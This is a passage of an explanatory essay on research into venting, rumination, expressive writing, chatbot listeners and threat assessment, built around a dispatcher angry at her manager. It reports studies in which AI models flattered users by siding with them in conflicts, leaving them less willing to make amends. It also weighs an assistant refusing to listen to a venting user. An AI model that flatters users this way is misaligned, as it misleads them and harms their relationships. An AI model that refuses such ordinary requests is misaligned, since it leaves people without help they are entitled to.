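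In the second experiment, 700 other students each received an insult from an unseen partner. Some then hit a bag. The students next played a computer game against either the same partner or someone who had not insulted them, and chose the volume and length of the noise blast the loser would hear. Students who had read the article in favour of catharsis and then hit the bag were more aggressive than those who had read the article against it. If believing in catharsis worked like a placebo, they should have been less aggressive. An assistant that tells an angry user to let it all out gives similar advice to the favourable article, although the user would be typing rather than hitting a bag.

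That comparison shows the article's effect, but it can't isolate the effect of hitting the bag because both groups hit it. According to the press release, students who hit the bag were also more aggressive than those who did not.

In his 2002 experiment, Bushman varied what people thought about while they hit a punching bag. Each of 600 students wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with very low ratings and a handwritten comment, "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The feedback was attributed to a fictitious student with the opposite view.

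Bushman then divided the students into three groups of 200. He gave the rumination group boxing gloves and a photo of their supposed critic, and told them to think about that person while they hit a 70-pound bag for as long as they liked. The distraction group also hit the bag, but he showed them a photo of someone exercising and told them to think about getting fit. The control group sat quietly for two minutes.

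To measure anger, he asked the students to rate from 1 to 5 how well 15 adjectives, such as "annoyed" and "furious", described them at that moment. To measure aggression, he had them play 25 rounds of a reaction-time game against the critic. In each round, they chose the length and volume, from silence to 105 decibels, of the noise that would play if the critic lost.

| Group | Activity | Average anger (15 to 75) | Average aggression score |
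|---|---|---|---|
| Rumination | Hit the bag and thought about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Distraction | Hit the bag and thought about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Control | Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |

The aggression score combines the loudness and length of the blasts, and zero is the average for all 600 students. The rumination group was significantly angrier than both of the others and significantly more aggressive than the control group. The differences in aggression between the distraction group and each of the other two could be due to chance. Bushman's conclusion that hitting a bag can increase aggression even in distracted people therefore goes further than his data. Neither group that hit the bag was in a better mood than the control group.

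The rumination group matters most because it did what advocates of venting recommend. If the catharsis hypothesis were true, these students should have been the calmest afterward. They are also the closest match to the dispatcher, who is thinking about Colin the whole time she vents. Both bag groups did the same exercise, so their difference in anger must come from what they were thinking about. Physical exertion can't explain it, since the distraction group hit the bag more often, about 127 times on average, compared with 112 for the rumination group.

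The experiment has no group that sat still and thought about the critic, which would have been an even closer match to someone at a keyboard. Bushman also did not measure anger before the students hit the bag. His results would therefore look the same if everyone was calming down and the rumination group was doing so more slowly, so they don't establish that venting increases anger, as his comparison to putting out a fire with gasoline implies.

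The differences are also modest. A randomly chosen student from the rumination group would be angrier than one from the control group about 59 per cent of the time. No group was very angry on average. Even the rumination group averaged about 2 per adjective, which the form defined as "a little". The dispatcher, who has lost a promotion, is probably much angrier than that.

### How rumination prolongs anger

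Rumination means going over a grievance repeatedly without moving towards resolving it. Bushman explains why it might make people more aggressive using a theory by the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, which holds that aggressive thoughts are linked in memory to one another, to angry feelings and to urges to act. Having one of these thoughts makes the rest come to mind more easily. When the dispatcher types that Colin smiled while she took the blame, she may remember other times he smiled like that, feel her jaw tighten and think of what she would like to shout at him. Any of these can set off another angry thought.

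In 1998, Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema tested how writing about one's emotions affects anger. They had students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagine being in a similar situation. The students then wrote for 20 minutes. Some wrote about their emotions and themselves, answering prompts such as why they thought the way they did. Others wrote about dull topics, such as the layout of the local post office. The first group ended up angrier than the second.

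How people think about an angry memory also seems to affect whether they calm down. In a 2012 experiment, Thomas Denson, Michelle Moulds and Jessica Grisham asked students to recall something that had made them angry, then gave them different writing tasks. Students who analysed the causes and meaning of their feelings stayed about as angry as before, while those who took a more detached view of the event or wrote about something else calmed down. This fits Breuer and Freud's remark that a person can get over a humiliation by thinking it through, and it suggests that thinking about a grievance is not harmful in itself.

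Rumination can also make people more aggressive toward someone who had nothing to do with the original offence. Bushman describes two further experiments in which researchers provoked people and then had them either ruminate or think about something else. An assistant who had not provoked them then made a minor blunder, and the people who had ruminated treated the assistant more aggressively. In the second experiment, the rumination period lasted eight hours. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, the dispatcher might, after a weekend of brooding, be harsher toward a new driver who gets an address wrong.

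Denson has proposed a broader explanation, the multiple systems model, which covers thought, emotion, the brain and body, self-control, and behaviour. *Longitudinal associations between cybervictimization, anger rumination, and cyberaggression* explains that, according to this model, repetitive angry thinking drains the mental resources people need to control themselves. The dispatcher would then arrive on Monday angrier and less able to hold back a remark.

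The evidence that angry rumination weakens self-control is mixed. The idea resembles ego depletion, the theory that people use up a limited supply of self-control. When 23 laboratories tested that theory together in 2016, they found almost no effect. *Perceived academic stress is associated with reactive aggression through anger rumination* (2026), a study of Chinese high school students, notes that angry rumination reliably increases anger but that its link with people's ability to inhibit their actions varies by task.

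Research on daily life also supports the broader link between rumination and aggression. In *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors* (2023), researchers questioned people repeatedly during their daily lives. People were more likely to have aggressive thoughts, and to act aggressively, when they had been ruminating more. This shows that the link also appears outside laboratory experiments, but it can't prove that rumination was the cause, since a bad enough day could produce both.

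### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman (2024) pooled the results of 154 studies, with 184 separate samples and 10,189 participants. They sorted anger management activities by whether they raise physical arousal, such as hitting a bag and jogging, or lower it, such as deep breathing and meditation.

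They reported effects as Hedges's g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative number here means less anger, hostility or aggression. Activities that lower arousal had an average effect of −0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.82 to −0.43), a fairly large benefit. Activities that raise arousal made little or no difference on average, with an effect of −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09).

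For punching or kicking an object, Kjærvik and Bushman found an average effect of −0.13, which leans slightly towards less anger, but the interval of −0.30 to 0.03 includes zero and the figure comes from only seven results. VCU Magazine's *Anger mismanagement*, an article based on an interview with Kjærvik, reports that punching or kicking things seemed neither to reduce anger nor to inflame it. This counts against the catharsis hypothesis, but it is milder than Bushman's 2002 warning that venting makes people angrier and more aggressive.

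The two findings may be compatible. Bushman's rumination group hit a bag while thinking about an enemy, and the pooled figure does not separate people who did this from people who just hit something. His distraction group, which hit the bag while thinking about fitness, was no angrier than the students who sat still. The 2002 experiment may also have somewhat overestimated the effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, makes this kind of error easier to detect, but only four of the 146 results on arousal-raising activities came from preregistered studies.

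The averages also combine activities with very different effects. Jogging increased anger (effect size 0.71), while ball sports reduced it (−0.36). Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that jogging may be monotonous and that ball games are fun. If they are right, the type of activity matters as well as how much it raises the heart rate. They also found signs of publication bias in the research on arousal-raising activities, meaning that studies with certain results may have been more likely to be published.

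Most of the evidence for calming down comes from people who had not just been provoked, so it applies less clearly to someone like the dispatcher. Among recently provoked people, the average effect of calming activities shrank to −0.22, and the interval just reached zero. That result is too weak to support Kjærvik and Bushman's claim that these activities worked even for provoked people. The benefit was also much clearer when people rated their own anger than when parents, teachers or others rated it. There is good evidence that regular meditation or relaxation helps, but much less that ten deep breaths will calm someone who has just read an infuriating email.

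### What critics say

*Psychological Self-Help*, an online book, argues that experimenters have used the word "catharsis" too loosely. It says they apply the word to almost any display of emotion, including students hitting a bag while thinking about someone who criticised their essay, and then conclude that all catharsis is useless or harmful. According to the book, such displays have little to do with catharsis in therapy.

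The complaint is a fair defence of therapy. Breuer and Freud's patients spent hours with a doctor recovering painful memories, and experiments with boxing gloves do not refute that treatment. But the complaint does not justify the advice to punch a pillow, which the experiments tested quite directly. Venting to an assistant falls between the two, because the user puts her feelings into words for a listener, but there may be no plan for what she should do with them afterwards.

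Other critics doubt the measure of aggression. In 2014 Malte Elson and colleagues showed that researchers had scored the noise-blast game in many different ways, and that the choice of method could change a study's results. Bushman reported the same pattern for loudness and for duration, which is somewhat reassuring. But people in the game blast a stranger they will never meet, a few minutes after an insult. The dispatcher will see Colin again in two days and he has power over her job, so she has strong reasons to behave that the students lacked.

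A different challenge comes from physiological research, where the exception that Geen and Quanty allowed has held up fairly well. In *Ever at the ready for events that never happen*, the psychologist Jos Brosschot reports that in his own and others' anger research, people's blood pressure returned to normal faster if they could do something nasty to the person who had angered them, such as giving that person small electric shocks or a bad performance evaluation. Throwing bottles at a wall did not help.

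Catharsis in this limited sense may therefore be real, but it seems to depend on getting back at the target. This makes it harder to recommend private venting as a safe alternative to sending the email. Sending it is more likely to lower the dispatcher's blood pressure, but it also hurts Colin. The benefit would probably disappear if she expected him to retaliate, which he could easily do as a manager. Lower blood pressure also doesn't mean she will be less aggressive next time. According to VCU Magazine, Kjærvik has begun a meta-analysis of whether retaliation brings any meaningful emotional release.

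### Why venting feels good anyway

People who say that venting helps them may be right about how they feel. In *Boxing as an Intervention in Mental Health*, a review of research on boxing programmes, one participant says that hitting the bags makes things better every time. These programmes may also offer exercise, company and a routine, which may explain some of the benefit. But *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations among Junior High School Students* also reports experimental evidence that strongly provoked students felt fewer negative emotions and more positive ones after taking their anger out on someone else.

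*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* argues that players notice their mood improving and wrongly infer that their aggressive feelings have gone down. The dispatcher could make the same mistake after a satisfying rant. If an assistant asks whether she feels better and she sincerely says yes, the assistant learns about her mood but very little about how she will treat Colin.

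Believing in catharsis also draws angry people to aggressive activities. In a study covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *The ignorant and the furious*, Bushman and Jodi Whitaker had students read articles for or against catharsis. Angry students who had read the favourable article were more attracted to violent video games. In an earlier experiment, Bushman, Baumeister and Colleen Phillips gave some students a placebo and told them it would freeze their mood for a while. Students who believed in the value of expressing anger usually responded more aggressively to criticism, but not if they thought their mood couldn't change. This suggests that they lashed out to feel better.

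The belief has also shaped professional practice. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Is Catharsis Beneficial or Harmful?* that venting equipment has become standard in psychological counselling institutions in China, though research gives little support for it.

Relief still has some value, even if it doesn't improve anyone's behaviour. If the dispatcher feels less miserable at midnight and is no harsher on Monday, venting has helped her without harming Colin. But relief could also reward her for ranting. She might then come back every night and spend more and more time on the grievance, the pattern that rumination researchers warn about.

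### What punching bags can't show about words

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hitting things or exercising. Kjærvik and Bushman included writing, keeping a journal, shouting and online trolling in their search terms, but they report no results for writing or talking. Typing is less strenuous than boxing, so it may raise arousal less. Putting an accusation into words can also make it more convincing or reveal that it was unfair, which hitting something can't do.

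A 1975 field experiment by Ebbe Ebbesen, Birt Duncan and Vladimir Konečni comes much closer to the dispatcher's case, because the participants had a serious grievance and voiced it to someone who was not its target. They were aerospace workers whose company had just laid them off. In exit interviews, the interviewer invited some of them to criticise the company and others to criticise their supervisor. On a later questionnaire, they were more hostile towards whichever of the two they had criticised.

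But the interviewer had asked for criticism, and people may have wanted their questionnaire answers to match what they had just said. A questionnaire also measures attitudes, not behaviour. The study is a good reason for an assistant to avoid leading questions such as "What else has Colin done to you?", but a weaker reason to discourage someone from telling her story at all. How a writing session ends may also matter. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper written because of provocation*, Kanaya and Kawai (2024) found that insulted people calmed down if they threw away what they had written.

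The calm control group also does not show that an assistant should turn angry users away. Those students sat for two minutes after a rude comment from a stranger, with little else to be angry about. The dispatcher has a real grievance, and if the assistant refuses to listen, she may keep ruminating alone.

These studies give little support to surface-form assessment. The researchers varied what people thought about and did, not how offensive their language was. Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema made students angrier with a prompt that contained no hostile words. If rumination is the problem, an hour of polite messages about why Colin did it could leave the dispatcher angrier than one obscene sentence followed by a plan to speak to the personnel department.

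## When do writing and talking help, and what changes when a chatbot listens?

Some ways of putting a grievance into words seem to calm people, while others keep them angry. Much depends on what the writing or talking makes them do. If the dispatcher types "You are a liar and a coward, Colin" ten times, she only repeats an accusation. If she writes an account of the whole week of the scheduling mistake, she has to put events in order and may notice something she had missed. A listener can encourage her to do either, and a chatbot probably can too.

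### Expressive writing

The best-studied kind of private writing is expressive writing, which grew out of an experiment that the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall published in 1986. People write about something painful for 15 to 20 minutes a day over three or four days. Researchers tell them to explore their "deepest thoughts and feelings" without worrying about grammar, as *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* explains. A comparison group usually writes about something dull.

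In 1998 Joshua Smyth pooled 13 studies of expressive writing. *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors* gives his overall result as d = 0.47, meaning the writers did nearly half a standard deviation better than the comparison groups on a mix of physical and psychological measures. Later reviews were less encouraging. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies found a benefit about a third as large. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that found benefits and three that found none. *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* reports no significant effect on negative mood. Expressive writing probably helps a little on average and does not help some people at all.

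According to *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, people's mood can get worse immediately after they write, and any benefit tends to show up later. This may be why the students in Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema's experiment were angrier right after emotional writing. The number of sessions also seems to matter, according to *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress*. A single late-night session of angry writing is therefore not much like the method that researchers tested.

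Most of this research also concerns trauma, illness or stress. Kanaya and Kawai found only one experiment that used expressive writing on anger. In that study, anger was more likely to fall when people described their emotion in the past tense.

Writing may still be better than brooding. Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues asked students to spend the same amount of time either writing or thinking about their worst experience. Four weeks later, the writers reported higher life satisfaction and better mental health than the thinkers, according to *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing*. The writing group had only about twenty students, but the result makes sense because writing requires moving on to the next sentence, while someone who is brooding can keep repeating the same thought.

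### Letters that nobody sends

Therapists sometimes ask a client to write a letter to someone who hurt them, but not send it. The client can be as harsh as she likes without facing a reply, and she can reread the letter afterwards. The dispatcher might want something similar from an assistant, but there is little controlled evidence on the effects of the letter by itself.

A related technique, empty-chair work, has better support. The client speaks to an empty chair as if the other person were sitting in it. Sandra Paivio and Leslie Greenberg tested it in 1995 on 34 people with unresolved bad feelings towards someone important to them, and they improved more than people who attended an educational group. But a therapist guided them for weeks, helping them work out what they had needed from the other person, so the trial doesn't show that writing insults alone would have the same effect.

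People may also end up reading a letter that was never sent. After the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863, Abraham Lincoln wrote a bitter letter to General George Meade, criticizing him for letting the Confederate army escape. Lincoln never signed or sent it, but anyone can read it today.

Getting rid of the letter may be part of what helps. Kanaya and Kawai had 50 Japanese students write a short essay, then gave them low marks and an insulting comment. The students were promised that nobody would read what they wrote next, and spent three minutes writing down what had angered them and why. Half then crumpled the paper and threw it in a bin, and the other half put it in a folder on the desk. On a scale from 1 to 6, average anger fell from 3.34 to 1.87 among those who threw the paper away, close to its level before the insult. Among those who kept it, it fell only from 3.45 to 2.64. A second experiment,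 with 46 people and a shredder, had a similar result.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Kanaya and Kawai calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and they treat a value above 3 as support. On the key question, whether anger changed differently in the two groups, the values were 1.17 and 1.62. Everyone in the experiments wrote, so the results can't show whether writing helped. The researchers measured anger almost immediately and did not measure aggression.

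The researchers expect the method to work on digital devices but tested it only on paper, so it is unknown whether deleting a chat would calm the dispatcher as throwing away a page might. Leaving the chat in her history is more like keeping the page in the folder on the desk.

### Stepping back

Self-distancing means looking at an upsetting event as an outside observer would. The dispatcher might picture herself in the meeting with Colin, seen from across the room. In a 2005 study, Ethan Kross, Özlem Ayduk and Walter Mischel asked people to recall something that had made them angry and consider why they felt as they did. Those who did this from a distance were less upset than those who relived the event through their own eyes. So asking why can help, provided the person doesn't relive the event while answering.

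Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012), in *Flies on the wall are less aggressive*, tested whether people can distance themselves from a provocation straight after it happens. The researchers rudely rebuked students who were working on difficult anagrams, then told some to replay the scene through their own eyes and others to watch it like a fly on the wall. According to the British Psychological Society, the fly-on-the-wall group was less aggressive than the other students. They were also calmer than a control group given no instructions, which Medical Xpress (2012) takes as a sign that people naturally relive a provocation.

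These students stepped back because an experimenter told them to. Kanaya and Kawai, citing a later review by Kross and Ayduk, warn that people often can't do this in the heat of the moment. A listener could give the instruction, and a chatbot could do so at any hour, but these experiments did not involve chatbots.

### Comfort and recovery

People talk to others about 80 to 95 per cent of their emotional episodes, according to research by the Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé, who calls this the social sharing of emotion. But *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews studies in which people who talked about an emotional event did not reliably get over it any faster. Events they had kept secret troubled them no more than events they had shared. Yet people consistently felt that talking had done them good.

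To find out why, Nils and Rimé had 89 people watch a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling, whom the researchers had secretly told how to respond. Some listeners were warm and sympathetic, and others stayed neutral. Half the listeners in each group also offered a more hopeful way to see the film, for example by pointing out that such footage had led to tougher laws, and the other half gave no opinion. Two days later, the participants watched the film again.

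| Measure | Sympathy | No sympathy | Reframing | No reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset just after talking (1 to 10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
| Upset two days later (1 to 10) | No clear effect | No clear effect | 5.70 | 7.08 |
| Closeness to the listener just after talking (1 to 7) | 6.46 | 5.95 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Sympathy made people feel closer to their listener and less lonely, but they were more upset by the film at first and no less upset two days later. Reframing, or helping someone see an event differently, lowered distress on both days. People who had received sympathy were somewhat more likely to believe the conversation had helped, though this difference could be due to chance.

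Rimé argues that an emotion persists as long as a person interprets the event in the same way. If the dispatcher tells a friend that Colin betrayed her, and the friend agrees, she relives the betrayal without seeing it any differently. The friend's sympathy meets a different need, for company and understanding, and the dispatcher may mistake that relief for having got over the betrayal.

A 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé describe, supports the same conclusion. After watching an upsetting film, people talked to a supportive listener, talked to one who challenged their view of it, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than those who had not talked.

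Both experiments used films, and being horrified by a film is different from being angry with one's manager. Nils and Rimé's listeners also had good news to offer that was true. There may be no good news about a lost promotion, and if Colin did what the dispatcher says, a cheerful reinterpretation would be false.

The two kinds of response did not interfere with each other, so a listener can offer both, but the order may matter. Nils and Rimé note that people mostly share their feelings to get support, and that they do most of their talking soon after the event, when they are not very open to a new perspective. A friend who starts with "maybe Colin was under pressure" may find the other person unreceptive.

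### Going over it together

Friends can also prolong a grievance by talking about it. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for going over a problem repeatedly with someone else. She found that young people who did it more had closer friendships but were also more depressed and anxious. In a 2007 study, Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed schoolchildren for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships for both boys and girls, and increases in depression and anxiety among the girls. The closeness makes the habit hard to stop.

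A friend eventually gets tired or wants to talk about something else, while a chatbot can answer for as long as the dispatcher keeps typing. That is a reason to worry about co-rumination with chatbots, but Rose studied children and their friends, and applying her results directly to an adult and a machine would be a large step.

Rant websites, where people post their anger for strangers to read, are a closer comparison in one way, because the ranter types to someone who has no part in the quarrel. In *Anger on the internet* (2013), the psychologist Ryan Martin and colleagues surveyed visitors to one such site. All 24 who posted rants said they usually felt calm and relaxed afterwards, according to Vice. But they also reported being angrier than most people and expressing their anger in unhealthy ways. Most wanted other users' replies to validate how they felt, according to Medical Xpress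 (2013).

Martin and colleagues then asked students to read rants for five minutes and write one for another five. Most ended up in a worse mood. The study can't show whether reading or writing worsened their mood, and angry people may be more likely to visit rant sites. A rant site also differs from a private chat because posting there transmits the words to other people.

### Chatbots as listeners

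Many people already use chatbots for this kind of conversation. Surveys cited in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 per cent of teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and that nearly half of people under 30 had asked one for relationship advice.

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, tested venting directly by asking 150 people to describe a frustrating experience with another person, once to a chatbot and once in a written journal. The two sessions were a week apart, in varying order. According to Singapore Management University, the chatbot was Snapchat's My AI and the journal was a Word document. Anger, frustration and fear were lower after using the chatbot, but sadness and stress were not. People did not feel they had more social support.

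This is direct evidence that a chatbot's replies can add something to private writing, at least briefly. But the study had no comparison group that waited ten minutes without venting, so part of the calming could be due to time. The researchers also asked only how people felt, not how they later treated the person they had complained about.

Other trials have similar gaps. In *From Dyads to Groups*, for example, 150 people recalled a conflict with a friend or relative and then rated whether one or several AIs had made them feel better and more able to cope. In a trial of a relationship chatbot called Amanda, one session helped people with relationship conflict about as much as a writing task did, according to Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025). So for some purposes, a good writing exercise may help as much as a conversation.

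The study closest to the dispatcher's situation is by Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to recall a recent work event that had made them angry and discuss it over at least five rounds of messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every reply, although half of the participants believed they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. The chatbot always tried to reframe the event, for instance by suggesting that a difficult colleague might have personal problems. For some participants, it also acknowledged and validated their feelings. The table gives the average fall in anger, on a scale from 1 to 7.

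| Participants believed they were talking to | Reframing only | Reframing and validation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| A human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Adding validation helped, but only by about a quarter of a point. Average anger across all groups fell from 5.31 but was still 4.10 afterwards. Li and Shih had no group that received validation without reframing, and none that skipped the conversation. Their results support combining validation with reframing, but can't show how much either would do alone.

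They also can't show whether people calm down less when they know the listener is an AI. Li and Shih dropped 87 people who did not believe in Emily Carter, which may have left more trusting people in the human-listener group. In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 279 people who vented, and the benefits were about the same whether people thought they were talking to a chatbot or a human. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that low expectations can help, because people who don't expect an AI to understand emotion may get more out of its support after a minor upset, though a lost promotion is a more serious one.

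### When the chatbot takes the user's side

An assistant can validate a feeling without endorsing what the user believes or did. If it tells the dispatcher "That would make most people furious," it accepts her anger, but if it says "You did nothing wrong, and he is a coward," it accepts her verdict on Colin without having heard from him. Li and Shih's chatbot validated feelings, while Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of chatbots validating actions, which they treat as part of "social sycophancy," their term for excessive affirmation of the user.

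They first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did this. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Reddit's voters aren't always right. The tests also ran between March and August 2025, so the figure describes an older generation of models.

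The experiments on people are more relevant to venting. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. On a seven-point scale of how right they had been, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher than those who talked to the other. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, was about half a point lower. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

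Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and reported a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. They also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict. After disapproving replies, 75 per cent of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after agreeable ones. What an assistant tells the dispatcher in private could therefore change what she later sends to Colin, even if the assistant writes none of the email.

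These experiments had no neutral chatbot because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as agreement. It therefore isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the agreeable chatbot making people stubborn and how much from the disapproving one making them contrite. The experiments also don't show that people were worse off than if they had talked to nobody.

A friendly tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that an assistant can be warm without causing this harm, as long as it doesn't take the user's side. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

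The written scenarios in these experiments described people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the dispatcher may well be in the right. If Colin really did blame her for his mistake, she has nothing to apologise for, and being less willing to make peace might even be healthy. But the assistant can't tell from her letter alone whether she is in the right.

### Three replies to the dispatcher

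Suppose she pastes the letter to Colin into a chat late on Friday and adds, "I can't stop thinking about this. I don't want to send it, I just need to get it out."

An assistant could agree and amplify: "He's a coward and he used you. You did nothing wrong. What else has he got away with?" She would probably like this reply. Nils and Rimé's results suggest sympathy would make her feel less alone, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. But the same experiments suggest she would become surer of her case and no closer to getting over it. The closing question is leading, like those in the exit interviews that left laid-off aerospace workers more hostile. If she comes back every night, the conversations would resemble co-rumination, though researchers still need to test whether chatbots cause the harm Rose found among friends.

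The assistant could refuse by saying, "I can't engage with insulting content about a real person." None of these studies tested a refusal; even the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments kept talking. The argument for refusing is that comfort alone does little for recovery. In Lepore's experiment, people with a supportive listener recovered no better than people who had not talked, so refusing might harm her less than one would expect. But the assistant would also lose the chance to help her see things differently. Li and Shih cite a 2011 experiment in which people doing a stressful task were calmer and had lower heart rates when someone validated their feelings than when someone dismissed them. A refusal could feel like a dismissal, although that is a guess.

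Or it could acknowledge the anger and help her step back: "Losing a promotion over a mistake you believe was his would make most people furious. If a colleague had watched that whole week from the corner of the office, what would they have seen each of you do?" The first sentence accepts her anger without confirming that the mistake was Colin's. To answer the question, she would have to take an outside view, as Mischkowski and colleagues asked their students to do, and return to Colin's conduct and examine it.

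This reply has the best support. When Li and Shih tested a chatbot that combined validation with reframing, people who were angry about work became less angry. Self-distancing has worked in experiments on people, but applying it here assumes that a question from a chatbot works like an instruction from an experimenter. The reply's wording also differs from that of Li and Shih's chatbot, which claimed to share people's feelings with lines such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well". An assistant that avoids such claims might not calm people as much.

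The assistant shouldn't aim only to calm her down. Li and Shih also point out that anger can move people to confront unfair treatment. If the assistant keeps suggesting that Colin may have had a hard week, she might drop a complaint that she ought to make. The question about the colleague in the corner partly avoids this, because an honest answer could show that Colin lied. She could then take a clear account of the week to the personnel department on Monday. If she just wants to be heard that night, the assistant can leave the question for later.

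## What do threat assessors look at besides hostile wording?

If the dispatcher is only angry, a chatbot that helps her step back from her anger has probably done enough. If she means to hurt Colin Marsh, that may not be enough. Threat assessors, who include police officers, psychologists and school staff, have to tell these two situations apart. They have learned to pay more attention to what someone has been doing, and whom they have told about it, than to how hostile they sound.

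### Making a threat and posing a threat

Making a threat means saying that one will do harm, while posing a threat means behaving in a way that leads towards doing it. A man who shouts "I'll kill you" across a car park and then drives home has made a threat but may not pose one. An employee who buys a gun and works out when her manager leaves the building may pose a threat without ever making one.

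The best-known evidence for this distinction comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the US Secret Service, the agency that guards the president, began in 1992. According to Fein and Vossekuil's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000), it covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Their targets included presidents, judges, business executives and celebrities. Sixty-seven of the 83 acted alone.

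Forty-three of these people carried out an attack, and none had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Among all 83, fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or a law enforcement agency. But about two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

An attacker has an obvious reason not to threaten the target, since a threat gives the target time to take precautions. But the project may understate how often dangerous people make threats. Someone who writes to the president threatening to shoot him can expect a visit from federal agents, and if that visit prevents an attack, the writer never enters a study of attackers. Fein and Vossekuil accept that a prompt response may have stopped many people who made threats, and they still tell investigators to look into every threat.

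The project also can't show what share of people who make threats go on to attack, because it started with attackers and looked backwards. Its findings show that people who make no threats may still be dangerous, but not that making a threat is a sign of harmlessness.

Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to consider four things: the possible attacker, recent events in that person's life, the situation around them, and the target. More than half of the 83 had gone through a major loss or setback in the previous year. The dispatcher's choice of insults would therefore matter much less to an investigator than how she has coped with earlier disappointments, what losing the promotion has meant to her, whether her friends discourage or encourage talk of revenge, and how easily she could get to Colin when he is alone.

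### People who write letters

Studies of strange and hostile letters avoid one weakness of the Secret Service project by comparing people who took a further step with people who did not. In *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Hollywood Celebrities* (1991), Dietz, Matthews and colleagues compared 107 letter writers who tried to meet the celebrity with 107 who did not. Whether a letter contained a threat did not indicate whether its writer had tried to meet the celebrity.

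*Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (1991), a companion study by the same team, covered 86 people, half of whom had pursued an encounter with a politician. Twenty of the 86 had threatened assassination. People who made threats, whatever the kind of harm, were significantly less likely to pursue an encounter than people whose letters were inappropriate in other ways.

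A later review in the National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) combined these two studies with four others. People were more likely to approach a public figure if their messages contained no threats or antagonism. They were also more likely to do so if they had a serious mental illness, asked for help, or contacted several people in several ways. A reviewer using surface-form assessment would miss many letters that should worry a bodyguard, since a request for help is rarely offensive.

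However, approaching someone is not the same as attacking them. A man who brings a petition to a senator's office and a man who brings a knife have both approached the senator. These studies are good evidence that hostile wording doesn't predict a visit, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't predict violence.

In *Threat Assessment and Management Strategies* (2008), Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston call people who intend violence "hunters" and people who only want to frighten others or draw attention to themselves "howlers". According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the terms grew out of Calhoun's research on threats against federal judges and Weston's work with the California Highway Patrol. In a talk reported by SHRM, a trainer warned that both kinds can be dangerous, though hunters are usually more lethal.

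The names "hunter" and "howler" are a useful reminder to watch for quiet people, but they can mislead an assessor who treats them as fixed types. A howler may send threatening messages for a year and then begin preparing an attack. A howler who never attacks anyone can still do serious harm through the messages alone.

These findings don't apply directly to Colin, because presidents and film stars mostly receive threats from strangers, while the dispatcher works with Colin and knows his habits. Calhoun and Weston describe an "intimacy effect", in which direct threats predict violence better the closer the relationship between the two people. A threat from a former husband is much more alarming than the same threat from a stranger. A colleague falls somewhere in between, so if the dispatcher emails "I'll be waiting by your car on Thursday," research on celebrities should not reassure Colin.

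### Telling someone else

Leakage means telling a third party about an intention to harm a target. The term comes from Mary Ellen O'Toole's 2000 FBI study of school violence, which used it broadly for any clue to violent thoughts or feelings, including doodles and tattoos. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, narrowed it to communications of an intent to do harm. They think people leak for many reasons, such as excitement, anxiety or a wish for attention, and doubt that attackers generally do so because they want to be stopped.

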